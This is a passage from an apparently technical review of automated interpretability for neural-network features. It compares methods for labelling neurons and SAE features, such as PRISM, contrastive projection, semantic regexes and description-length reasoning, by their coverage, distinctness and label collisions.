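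Even the best 0.6% of OpenAI's labels missed, on average, half the inputs that activated the neuron. Their average coverage was 0.50 and their average distinctness was 0.64, with an F1-score of 0.56. Labels taken from other neurons had an F1-score of zero, so the labels did carry information. Within this group, the original score did not predict which labels were more accurate. That score used only ten texts per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random, so it would rarely have included a weakly activating member.

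In calculating the figure of 0.50, Huang and colleagues treated any activation above zero as active, so missing a barely active input counted as much as missing a strongly active one. The active inputs also included some of the sentences GPT-3.5 had written to fit the label. A different mix of sentences would have given a different figure, so 0.50 isn't an estimate of coverage in ordinary text.

A label can be too broad and too narrow at once. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on names like "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it often failed to respond to days that did not follow "on". A label that mentioned the preposition might have avoided both errors without being much longer. Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but was just as active on words like "major" and "drastic", so the label missed the opposite half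 of the concept. At least 6 of the 100 labels that the researchers inspected missed opposites in this way. Most of the misses, however, involved things that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group, as one would expect if the neurons were polysemantic.

Vague wording makes some of these errors hard to count. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, only the ingredients of pizza, or both. A broad reading of the label covers more members and also produces more false alarms.

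### Showing the explainer weaker examples

One possible remedy is to show the explainer members from the whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 40 example texts for each of about 500 SAE features: taking the strongest, sampling at random from all the texts that activate the feature, and taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. The explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label from each set.

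The tests of the labels used 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. In the detection test, a model read the label and decided which texts activated the feature. In the token test, it decided whether the marked words in a text activated the feature. A third test compared numerical representations of the label and the texts. The table gives median scores, and guessing would score about 0.5.

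| Examples shown to the explainer | Detection | Tokens | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| random active texts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| equal numbers from each tenth | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| none (label from another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences in overall scores are small compared with the variation between features, and labels written from the strongest examples scored higher on the similarity test. These labels were better at rejecting inactive texts but worse at recognising active ones, especially those with weak activations, and the overall scores combine these opposite effects. Using the strongest examples therefore mostly traded coverage for distinctness.

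These scores also understate false alarms because half the test texts were active, which is the sampling problem that Oikarinen and colleagues describe. A label can score slightly better on a balanced test and have much worse distinctness in use. Suppose one label applies to 50% of active texts and 5% of inactive ones, and a broader label applies to 65% and 15%. On the balanced test, the broader label is slightly more accurate, at 0.75 against 0.725. But if only one text in 1,000 activates the feature, the narrower label produces about 100 false alarms for every hit and the broader one about 230.

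Weaker examples can reveal members that the explainer would otherwise miss, but they can also hide a theme that is obvious without them. One feature responded to "buffer" and similar words. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, as in physical barriers or data processing. Given the whole range of examples, it also noticed "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy on the detection test rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature responded to food, especially leftovers. The strongest examples led to a good label, with an accuracy of 0.89, while random examples led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which did little better than guessing, at 0.54.

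Paulo and colleagues say that the strongest examples often give more concise labels, but they don't report average lengths. In the two cases they print, the labels from the strongest examples are longer, at 32 words against 29 for the buffer feature and 38 against 24 for the food feature. So better coverage doesn't always take more words, though two cases can't show what usually happens. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median detection score only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, and with 60 examples it was 0.73.

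### PRISM's five descriptions

If one short description can't cover a polysemantic feature, a method can write several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives every feature five descriptions:

1. Sampling by percentile. PRISM runs the network on web texts of 512 tokens and ranks them by their average activation. It divides the top 1% into 1,000 equal steps and takes one text from each, which spreads the sample over more of the range than a list of the top 20 would.
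2. Clustering. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the texts into five clusters, so that each text is in the cluster whose average it is closest to.
3. Describing each cluster. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest texts in a cluster, with the most active words marked, and writes a phrase for what they have in common.

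OpenAI listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly responding to a single concept, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words like "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

The researchers scored the descriptions with Kopf and colleagues' method, using ten texts that Gemini wrote to match each description and 1,000 control texts. The table gives the average AUC for about 60 features per row. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses labels from Bills and colleagues' method for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method for the rest.

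| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 overstates PRISM's advantage, because 0.85 is the score for the best of five descriptions and 0.64 is the score for a single one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65 on average. It is fairer to say that PRISM's best description beats the best of five random ones by 0.20, and that its average description is about as good as the older single label.

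These figures come from tests on generated texts, so they are closer to measures of distinctness and don't measure coverage. Five descriptions of different things, each as good as the old label, would probably cover more members together than the old label does. To find out how many more, a researcher would have to count how many members in a fresh sample fit at least one of the five.

PRISM gives the reader five descriptions instead of one, even when a feature has only one theme. For one feature, almost every description mentioned units of time, and a person who labelled the same clusters wrote "time measurements" for most of them. PRISM measures this overlap by comparing the descriptions' meanings, but it doesn't merge the duplicates. The descriptions overlapped most for the Gemma SAE features, where even the best of the five scored no better than a single label. On this evidence, several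 descriptions are worth the extra reading for neurons, but not yet for SAE features.

PRISM is also slow. Describing one feature takes about nine minutes on one high-end processor, so describing a dictionary of 34 million features would take nearly 600 years on that processor. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their method, which gives each feature a single label, costs $200 per million features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a system that proposes competing explanations and repeatedly tests them on new prompts. They report that it improves on labels written in one attempt.

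### Are weak activations only noise?

There is some evidence that weak activations are noise, in which case a label loses nothing by ignoring them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. Another feature activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, and only some of its weaker activations have anything to do with spacecraft. The paper calls this pattern common and the weaker activations "noisier". La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco's results for an image network are further evidence, because most of their formulas for its very weakest activations were also found in an untrained network.

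However, less uniform activations are not necessarily noise. International conflict is broader than nuclear weapons, but it is still a concept. For Paulo and colleagues' buffer feature, the label that included "buff" and "Buffy" was much more accurate on texts from the whole range. The feature's weak activations were therefore not pure noise, because no label could predict pure noise on new texts.

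PRISM's results for weaker activations don't settle whether the noise view is right, because an accurate description of weakly activating texts would score poorly, just as a bad one would. Descriptions of texts from the bottom quarter of the activation range scored 0.53 on average, almost the same as random descriptions, while those from the top quarter scored 0.65. But an accurate description of weakly activating texts should lead Gemini to write more such texts, and the test gives these low scores by design.

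A predictable weak activation may still make no difference to the network's output. "Buffy" shares its first letters with "buffer", but the faint response it causes might not affect later layers. A researcher could test this by setting a feature's activation to zero on texts where it is weakly active, then comparing the change in the output with the change caused by an equally large random adjustment. Liu and Deng ran a similar experiment on features that their method had linked to particular output words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off such a feature changed its word's score more than switching off a comparable feature did. But they tested each feature only on the text that activated it most. Repeating the experiment over the whole range of activations would show whether the weak ones matter too.

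How much a label misses by leaving out weak activations also depends on how many there are. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 texts and of 1 on 9,900 others. If its effect on the output is proportional to its activation, the weak activations account for 91% of the total effect. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, they account for about half, and if it grows with the cube, for 9%. A label that left them out would still describe most of what the feature does only in the last case.

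Some uses require a label that covers weak activations even if they have no effect. For example, an engineer might set an alarm to go off whenever a feature for nuclear weapons is active. If the feature is weakly active on every news report about a border dispute, every such report will set off the alarm, whether or not the network uses those activations. The engineer can raise the alarm's threshold, but "nuclear weapons" then accurately describes only the activations above it, so the label needs to include the threshold.

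## Why does one short label often fit several features?

A label that covers a feature's members can still fail to be distinct in two ways. First, it may also apply to inputs that do not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia labelled it "third-person singular verbs", but texts generated from that label did not activate it. Second, several features may share the same label, which is called a collision. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyses a collection in which human experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 different features.

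A label can be too broad, shared by several features, or both. The label "third-person singular verbs" is too broad even if no other feature has it. Now suppose that 100 texts in a test set contain plural nouns, and that two features labelled "plural nouns" are both active on all 100 and on nothing else. The label has a coverage and a distinctness of 1 for each feature, but readers can't use it to tell the two apart. If one feature is instead active only on 50 of these texts, the scientific ones, and the other only on the remaining 50, the shared label is also too broad, and its distinctness is 0.5 for each feature.

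*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) lists overly broad labels and labels that don't distinguish features well enough as separate weaknesses of current methods. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, the strongest evidence for a label addresses both weaknesses. It comes from testing the label with difficult counterexamples and showing that the label separates the feature from similar ones.

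### 722 features and 235 labels

McCann's data come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a project that traced how two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, carry out tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Project members looked at each SAE feature's activations and wrote a label for it, averaging three words. They used only 235 different labels for 722 features. 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 40% with at least nine others.

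Bits measure how much a label narrows down the possibilities, and each bit is one yes-or-no choice. Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits. If n features share a label, a reader still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one, so the label supplies log₂ 722 − log₂ n bits.

| Label | Features with it | Bits supplied | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
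| plural animate nouns | 36 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| "she" | 10 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| any label used once | 1 | 9.5 | 0 |

Averaged over all the features, a label supplies 6.65 bits of information about which feature it describes and leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). "Plural nouns", the label for 101 of the 722 features, accounts for a third of that uncertainty (101/722 × 6.66 = 0.93 bits). If the experts had used all 235 labels equally often, only about 1.6 bits would have remained. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from a few labels that the experts used often, while more than half of the labels belong to just one feature.

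McCann argues that collisions are inevitable because there are far fewer short labels than features. This is true of the labels people actually write, but not of three-word phrases in general. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, far more than the number of features in a dictionary of 34 million, though most of those sequences are nonsense. The experts still had room to be more specific, since "plural algebra nouns" is only one word longer than "plural nouns", but they usually chose not to be.

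Some of the people who wrote the labels recorded the missing detail in a separate note. Seventy of the 722 features have a note, and 39 of the notes (56%) contain a hedge such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". The 56% can't be applied to all the labels, because people are more likely to add a note when a label doesn't quite fit, and the 39 features with hedged notes are only 5% of the total. Notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and a tendency to predict the words "are" and "were". A label can therefore leave out information its writer already had, and people who read only the label on a website or in a paper won't see it.

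The collision rate depends heavily on which features the experts labelled. All 15 of the most common labels concern singular and plural words or the pronouns "he" and "she", as one would expect from a study of grammatical agreement. A random sample of 722 features would probably be more varied and have fewer collisions, while a complete dictionary has many more features to tell apart. The 82% is therefore not an estimate for either. (McCann's totals also don't quite add up. He counts 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, and removing the one duplicate he mentions would leave 746, not 722. The difference is too small to affect the overall picture.)

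Counting only identically worded labels also understates the overlap. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, with 18, 14 and 9 features, although their meanings are hard to tell apart.

### Can features in different layers deserve the same label?

A network passes information from layer to layer, so a feature in layer 10 may represent the same concept as one in layer 9, and the same label would then be correct for both. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers have very similar features, so this must happen often. A label describes what a feature responds to, not where it is, so features in different layers can correctly share one even though, as McCann replies, they are distinct parts of the mechanism. He accepts that some shared labels may be harmless and may even reveal how the model works.

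McCann's figures can be used to test how much of the problem this explains. For each of the 15 most common labels, he gives the number of features and the number of sites they come from, where a site is one component of one layer. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 sites, so even if every site has one legitimate "plural nouns" feature, 83 remain unexplained. The 15 labels together cover 326 features, and their site counts add up to 102. Allowing one feature per label at each site leaves 224 features, or 69%, that share a label and a site with one already counted. If McCann counted the same layer and component in the two models as a single site, the allowance could at most double, which would still leave 122.

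The pattern is similar for the rarer labels. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 46 appear in only one layer, so the objection doesn't apply to them. All ten "she" features come from a single site.

Features at the same site may still be variants of one concept. An SAE with a large dictionary often splits a broad concept into several narrower features, and the notes about algebra and scientific writing suggest that this happened here. The label "plural nouns" would then fit the whole family but be too broad for each member. Naming the site as well as the label would still leave, on average, at least log₂(101/18), or about 2.5 bits, of uncertainty about which "plural nouns" feature is meant.

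Whether it matters that several features share a label depends on what the label is for. Every SAE feature already has a serial number, which identifies it uniquely but doesn't explain it. A list of serial numbers would get the highest possible score on McCann's measure of information, so the measure is useful only alongside coverage and distinctness. Shared labels cause trouble when people use them in place of the numbers. If a researcher reports that a model "uses a plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, the claim could refer to any of 101 features, and someone who wants to check it by switching the feature off doesn't know which one to switch off.

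### Why the usual scores don't reveal collisions

In the standard test, a language model predicts from the label which texts activate the feature. McCann points out that the score depends only on the label and the feature's activations, so two features with the same label and the same activations must get the same score. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" is therefore no evidence that the label fits this feature better than the 100 others.

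He proposes two corrections. The simpler one divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, which lowers the score for "plural nouns" from 0.95 to 0.009. But changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" for one feature would restore its full score without telling the reader anything new. The correction also lowers the score when a label is repeated across layers, which is harmless.

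The better correction, called discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its closest neighbours:

1. Find the eight features whose active texts overlap most with those of the feature.
2. For each neighbour, take four pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the feature and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. Ask a language model how well the feature's label fits each text.
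4. Count the share of pairs in which the label fits the feature's own text better.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, however accurate it is. With 32 pairs per feature, McCann estimates that the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a standard score. He hasn't tried it on real labels. No pair can separate two features that are active on exactly the same texts, so the test can't be used on them. No description of the inputs could separate them either, so a shared label seems right unless the features affect the output differently.

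McCann expects language models to give different features the same label at least as often as experts do, because the models see fewer examples and aren't rewarded for telling features apart. It is plausible that their labels share a meaning that often, but they probably share exact wording less often. One common method rarely words a label the same way twice, even for the same feature, as the results for semantic regexes below show. A count of identical labels would therefore be low for that method, although the features might be no easier to tell apart.

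### Penalising descriptions that would suit anything

An early remedy was to make generic descriptions less attractive to the labelling method. MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), describes units in image networks. It looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of image regions that most activate the unit. The first probability comes from a model trained on people's descriptions of such regions, and measures how likely someone would be to describe these ones as d. The second measures how likely d is as a description of any unit. The weight λ controls how strongly the method avoids commonplace descriptions.

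Suppose a unit's strongest images show spider webs in gardens, and the probabilities are as follows. The last two columns use natural logarithms.

| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plants | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| spider webs | 0.04 | 0.001 | **0.2** | 3.7 |
| spider webs on blue bicycles | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | −2.3 | **6.9** |

When λ is zero, "plants" scores highest because it is the description people are most likely to write. "Spider webs" scores highest when λ is between about 0.23 and 0.72. Above that, the description mentioning bicycles scores highest, because although hardly anyone would mention bicycles on seeing these images, they are even rarer in descriptions of other units.

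The second term directly discourages collisions. "Plural nouns" has a probability of 101/722 among the expert labels, so with λ = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the term would add 2.8 points for that label and 9.5 for one that appears only once, the same numbers of bits as before. But every added word makes a description less probable, so a high λ also favors longer descriptions. MILAN's penalty also depends on how common a description is, not on which inputs leave the unit inactive, so a rare phrase can still describe something incidental in the unit's strongest images, such as the garden around the web.

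### Adding similar images that don't activate the unit

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, try to keep incidental details out of labels by also giving the labelling method images that don't strongly activate the unit. They pair each strongly activating image with the most similar image in the dataset that activates the unit less than average. One of their units responds to cartons, and many of the images that activate it most strongly show cats sitting in cartons. A method given only those images may label the unit "cat". The paired images show cats without cartons, which rules that label out.

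They use these pairs at two stages. To generate candidate labels, they show nine activating images and their nine counterparts to a model that can read images, and it proposes three concepts of up to four words that are present in all the activating images and absent from the counterparts. For the carton unit, its suggestions included "cat in carton" and "carton". They compared this with showing the model only the activating images, using 200 SAE features and three labels for each.

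| | Activating images only | With counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels among the 600 | 390 | 529 |
| Average length in characters | 10.7 | 13.1 |

The labels became much less repetitive and 22% longer, an average increase of less than three characters. They also correlated better with the features' activations for all but one of the models that wrote them. Slightly longer labels can therefore keep many features from sharing a label, at least within a sample of 200 features. However, more varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since an explainer could also produce 529 different labels by guessing.

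The second stage chooses the best label from a list of candidates. An auxiliary model in the style of CLIP turns every image and every label into a list of numbers, or vector, so that matching images and labels have similar vectors. If p is the vector for an activating image and c is the vector for its counterpart, both of length 1, the method replaces p with

p − γ(p · c)c

where p · c measures how similar the two are and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This subtracts what the pair has in common. The method then adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose vector matches best.

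Nearly all of one feature's strongest images contained both a spider and a web, and other methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider". If, for example, the vector for one of these images is 0.8 parts spider and 0.6 parts web, with the two directions at right angles, "spider" matches best before the subtraction. If the counterpart is pure spider, the subtraction with γ = 1 removes the spider part and leaves 0.6 parts web. The real counterparts showed insects and spiders without webs, and the method's label was "spider web". One of the feature's strongest images has a web but no spider, which supports this label.

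The next table compares four methods that all choose from the same list of class names, so the gain doesn't come from longer labels. The first score is the unit's average activation on images generated from the label, as a percentage of its strongest activation on real photographs. The second is the correlation, across real images, between the unit's activation and a separate model's rating of how well the label fits the image. Both scores are averages over two sets of neurons and two sets of SAE features.

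| Method | Activation on generated images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.23 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | **0.28** |
| Contrastive method, γ = 1 | **40.9%** | 0.24 |

The contrastive method finds labels whose images activate the unit more strongly, which is mainly a sign of distinctness. Linear Explanations scores better on correlation, which covers the whole range of activation and so also reflects members that a label misses. This is partly because Linear Explanations fits its labels to the whole range. But the two columns together suggest that contrast makes the description of a unit's strongest activations more precise but does little for coverage.

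Subtraction can also remove too much. Another feature responded to elephants, and methods that used only activating images labelled it correctly. The counterpart images showed other animals in the same surroundings, so the subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method chose "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse in medical images of skin, where the auxiliary model barely distinguished activating images from their counterparts. With only the eight diagnoses as candidate labels, full subtraction gave the lowest correlation of all the methods, 0.12 against 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. After the researchers added labels generated from contrasting images, the version with γ = 0.5 had the highest, at 0.25. Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose γ in advance.

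### Revising labels against close counterexamples

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels for language model features on sentences that are similar to those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. If a label also applies to these sentences, it is too broad, and the method revises it. The explainer explores revisions as a tree, so it can develop several versions of an explanation. It also writes explanations as a set of separate components, so that a feature with several meanings doesn't have to fit under one vague label. Ma et al. report that the tree and the separate components both produced better explanations, and that close counterexamples exposed biases in existing methods.

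The counterexamples need to be similar to the texts that activate the feature, because a small random sample of inactive texts rarely includes any that fit the label. The half-random samples that Oikarinen and colleagues criticise have the same problem. For the feature that responds to the Dart programming language, ten tutorials on other languages would show that "web development instructions" is too broad.

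*SAGE* (2025) describes a system that, like Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's, tests several explanations for each feature on new texts and revises them. Its explanations were significantly better than those of earlier methods, both for predicting activations and for generating texts that activate the feature. However, each feature needs repeated rounds of writing and testing, whereas the standard method reads a set of examples once.

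Revising a label by adding conditions tends to lengthen it. "Web development instructions" can become "instructions for web development in Dart", and another revision may specify which objects the code has to mention. But replacing a general word with a specific one doesn't add length. "Dart code" is more distinct than the original label and also shorter.

### A small language for labels

Free text makes it hard to see whether two labels differ in meaning or only in wording. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace it with a small formal language, modelled on the patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

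- A symbol matches exact text. The symbol "color" matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches any form of a word. The lexeme "color" also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category. The field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

A label can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a politician's surname after a title. The researchers surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added elements to the language until it could describe every feature they examined.

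The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled features from three sets of SAEs, both in this language and with two standard methods that use ordinary English. To test consistency, it labelled each GPT-2 feature five times, each time from a different random sample of the texts that activate the feature. The measure was how often those labels were identical.

| Kind of label | Median length in characters | Identical labels for the same feature |
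|---|---|---|
| English, from 20 marked texts | 139 | 0.0% |
| English, from 5 texts with activation values | 55 | 12.2% |
| semantic regex, from 10 marked texts | 41 | 33.6% |

Semantic regexes are less than a third as long as the wordier English labels but only a quarter shorter than the others. Many of their characters are notation, as in `[:symbol 54:]`, which replaced a long sentence about the number 54 as a year, time or other reference. Counting identical labels also favours short ones, because two long sentences can have the same meaning but differ by a word. Even so, two samples of the same feature's texts led to different semantic regexes about two-thirds of the time.

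The researchers conclude that labels in the restricted language are as accurate as English ones. The evidence is strongest for texts generated from the labels, where statistical tests found semantic regexes at most slightly worse than English for all three sets of SAEs. On each of two measures of whether a label matches texts known to activate the feature, semantic regexes passed the same test for one set. They were also clearly better than the shorter English labels on several measures. These results support the claim that semantic regexes lose little distinctness more strongly than the claim that they lose no coverage.

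A user study with 24 AI experts tested whether people could use the labels. For each of 12 features, participants read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the first three phrases minus the activation on the fourth. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features.

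Individual cases show how excess words can mislead, as Grice feared. One feature responds to "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation about future events, so a participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a sentence that shouldn't activate the feature, but it did, strongly. Another English label described times in "the 'p.m.' format", which a participant took to mean any time in the evening, whereas everyone who was given the semantic regex included "p.m."

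Short labels failed in the opposite way, by leaving out detail. A feature for days of the week is most active when the day is part of a full sentence. Its semantic regex was just the field "days of the week", so many people wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more. Similarly, the field "musician" wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift.

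Semantic regexes don't reduce collisions and may well increase them. Two features in different layers of Gemma both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their semantic regexes were identical. Boggust and colleagues count this as a success, because it helps researchers notice that a model has duplicate features. McCann would count it as a collision. Identical labels are better for mapping what a model can represent, since different wording would suggest a difference that isn't there. Someone who wants to switch off only one of the two features needs the layer number to tell them apart.

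### Choosing the counterexamples

In these methods, the counterexamples serve as the opposing concept, so the choice of counterexamples determines what "distinct" means. Suppose a feature is active on 100 plural nouns in scientific texts. The counterexamples could be 100 singular nouns from the same texts, 100 plural nouns from novels, or both.

| Label | Distinctness against singular scientific nouns | Against plural nouns in novels | Against both |
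|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| scientific nouns | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| plural scientific nouns | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns in scientific writing. The label "plural nouns" is enough to distinguish them from singular nouns, and "scientific nouns" is enough to distinguish them from nouns in novels, so a method that uses only one of these comparisons will score its label as perfect. Only a method that uses both will find that the label needs a third word, as in "plural scientific nouns". People's descriptions likewise depend on the categories they have learned to tell apart.

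Real labels also depend on the comparison images. Bouanani and colleagues examined one feature whose activating images showed women in various settings, while its counterpart images mainly showed men. The contrastive labels focused on women. If the counterparts had shown the same settings without people, "person" would have separated the two groups just as well.

A label sharpened in this way can fail against a different set. If a unit responds only to a cat in a carton, comparison with images of cats without cartons will tend to produce the label "carton", as Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge. That label wrongly predicts a response to an empty carton, but the comparison includes no such image to reveal the error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem on a larger scale in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. Researchers often identify "reasoning"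 features by comparing a model's activations on texts with and without reasoning. When Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted a few associated tokens into texts without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of such features became active, depending on the model and data. The label "reasoning" distinguished the original two sets of texts, but many of the features were responding to words that often accompany reasoning.

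Sharpening a label can also make it miss some of the images that activate the neuron. Bouanani and colleagues accept any image with below-average activation as a counterexample, but a neuron in an image network can be slightly active on a large share of all images. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to 90 webs and weakly to 10 spiders without webs. If the spiders fall below the average, they become counterexamples, and the method moves the label away from them. "Spider web" then describes the strong activations very well, but its coverage is only 0.9 if any activation above zero counts, because the method treated the 10 spiders as images the neuron ignores. Requiring counterexamples to have zero activation would avoid this, but it would leave fewer similar images to choose from.

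## Is a shorter explanation more likely to be right?

A label that fits every image a researcher has checked may still fail on the next one. People tend to trust simple explanations, sometimes more than the evidence warrants, but there is also a mathematical reason to do so, because an explanation that is short compared with the data it fits is unlikely to fit by luck. However, a short explanation may not exist, and for many SAE features the obvious short label is false.

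### Counting the exceptions

Minimum description length is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data. Suppose two people have the same test images, and one wants to tell the other which of them activate a unit. She can send an explanation and then name the images it gets wrong. The best explanation makes the whole message shortest:

total length = L(explanation) + L(exceptions given the explanation)

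where L is a length in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 images and 1,024 labels, so that naming an image or a label takes 10 bits. The unit is active on 50 images: 45 of the 46 dogs, all four cats and a toy rabbit. The dog it ignores is a wet one on a beach. The table leaves out the few bits needed for "and", "or" and "not".

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
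|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| animal (applies to 249 images) | 10 | 201 | 2,010 | 2,020 |
| dog | 10 | 6 | 60 | 70 |
| dog or cat | 20 | 2 | 20 | **40** |
| (dog and not (wet and beach)) or cat or (toy and rabbit) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| image 7 or image 12 or … (50 images) | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The last explanation is perfectly accurate, but it takes as many bits as sending the data with no explanation. The method works like the earlier penalty of λ per word, except that the sizes of the vocabulary and the test set determine λ, which is 1 here.

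The shortest message is a good guide to the truth because there are few short explanations. Only 1,024 explanations can be written in 10 bits. An explanation unrelated to the unit, with an even chance of being right about each image, would be right about 30 images in a row about once in a billion tries. The chance that at least one of the 1,024 would do so by luck is about one in a million. But there are about a trillion explanations of 40 bits, and roughly 1,000 of them would be right about the same 30 images by luck.

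This argument doesn't assume that the unit is simple, because usually no short explanation will fit a complicated one. It does require a vocabulary chosen before anyone looks at the data, since a researcher could otherwise invent a one-word name for any 50 images. It also requires new images to come from the same source as the old ones, which they don't when a label is based only on a unit's strongest examples.

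### Definitions that have to fit a hidden rule

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measured how well short and long definitions work on new cases. Each problem contains several small "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects. Some objects have a property P, some have a property Q, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, run between objects. A hidden rule marks some objects as positive. A language model is given the worlds and the marks, and has to write one logical formula that picks out the positive objects.

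One hidden rule picks out an object if every S-arrow from it leads to something that has an S-arrow to an object with property Q. Formula length is the number of symbols, not counting brackets, and this rule is 15 symbols long.

In each of the full-observation task's 375 problems, the formula must pick out exactly the positive objects in every world. Every successful formula therefore has perfect coverage and distinctness on the given worlds, and successful formulas can differ only in length and in how they perform on new worlds. For the rule above, GPT-5.4 wrote the same 15-symbol formula, while GPT-5.2 wrote a 70-symbol formula that fitted the given worlds equally well.

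On another problem with a 15-symbol rule, GPT-5.2 wrote a correct 370-symbol formula that treats the given worlds as separate cases. Problems of that difficulty have ten worlds with at most 12 objects each, so sending all the marks would take at most 120 bits. At about 4 bits per symbol, the hidden rule takes 60 bits and GPT-5.2's formula takes nearly 1,500, more than ten times what the marks themselves would take.

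The contrastive task has 200 problems. In each, the formula must again match the marks exactly in seven or eight YES worlds. The task adds two or three NO worlds, where the marks come from a tempting but wrong rule and the formula must not match them exactly. Suppose the hidden rule is "has property P and an R-arrow to something". If every P object in the YES worlds has an R-arrow, the formula "has property P" fits them too. This formula can be ruled out by a NO world where exactly the P objects are marked, including one that has no R-arrow.

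Batzoglou then tested the successful formulas on new worlds labeled using the hidden rule. A formula matched a new world only if it was right about every object in it. In the table, "near" means at most one symbol longer than the hidden rule, and "longer" means two or more symbols longer. For the contrastive task, the figures are for new YES worlds.

| Model | Full observation: solved | New worlds matched, near | New worlds matched, longer | Contrastive: solved | New worlds matched, near | New worlds matched, longer |
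|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% | 78.0% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 88.7% | 15.9% | 82.5% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 92.6% | 24.8% | 79.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 93.6% | 56.9% | 78.5% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 96.6% | 30.4% | 66.5% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
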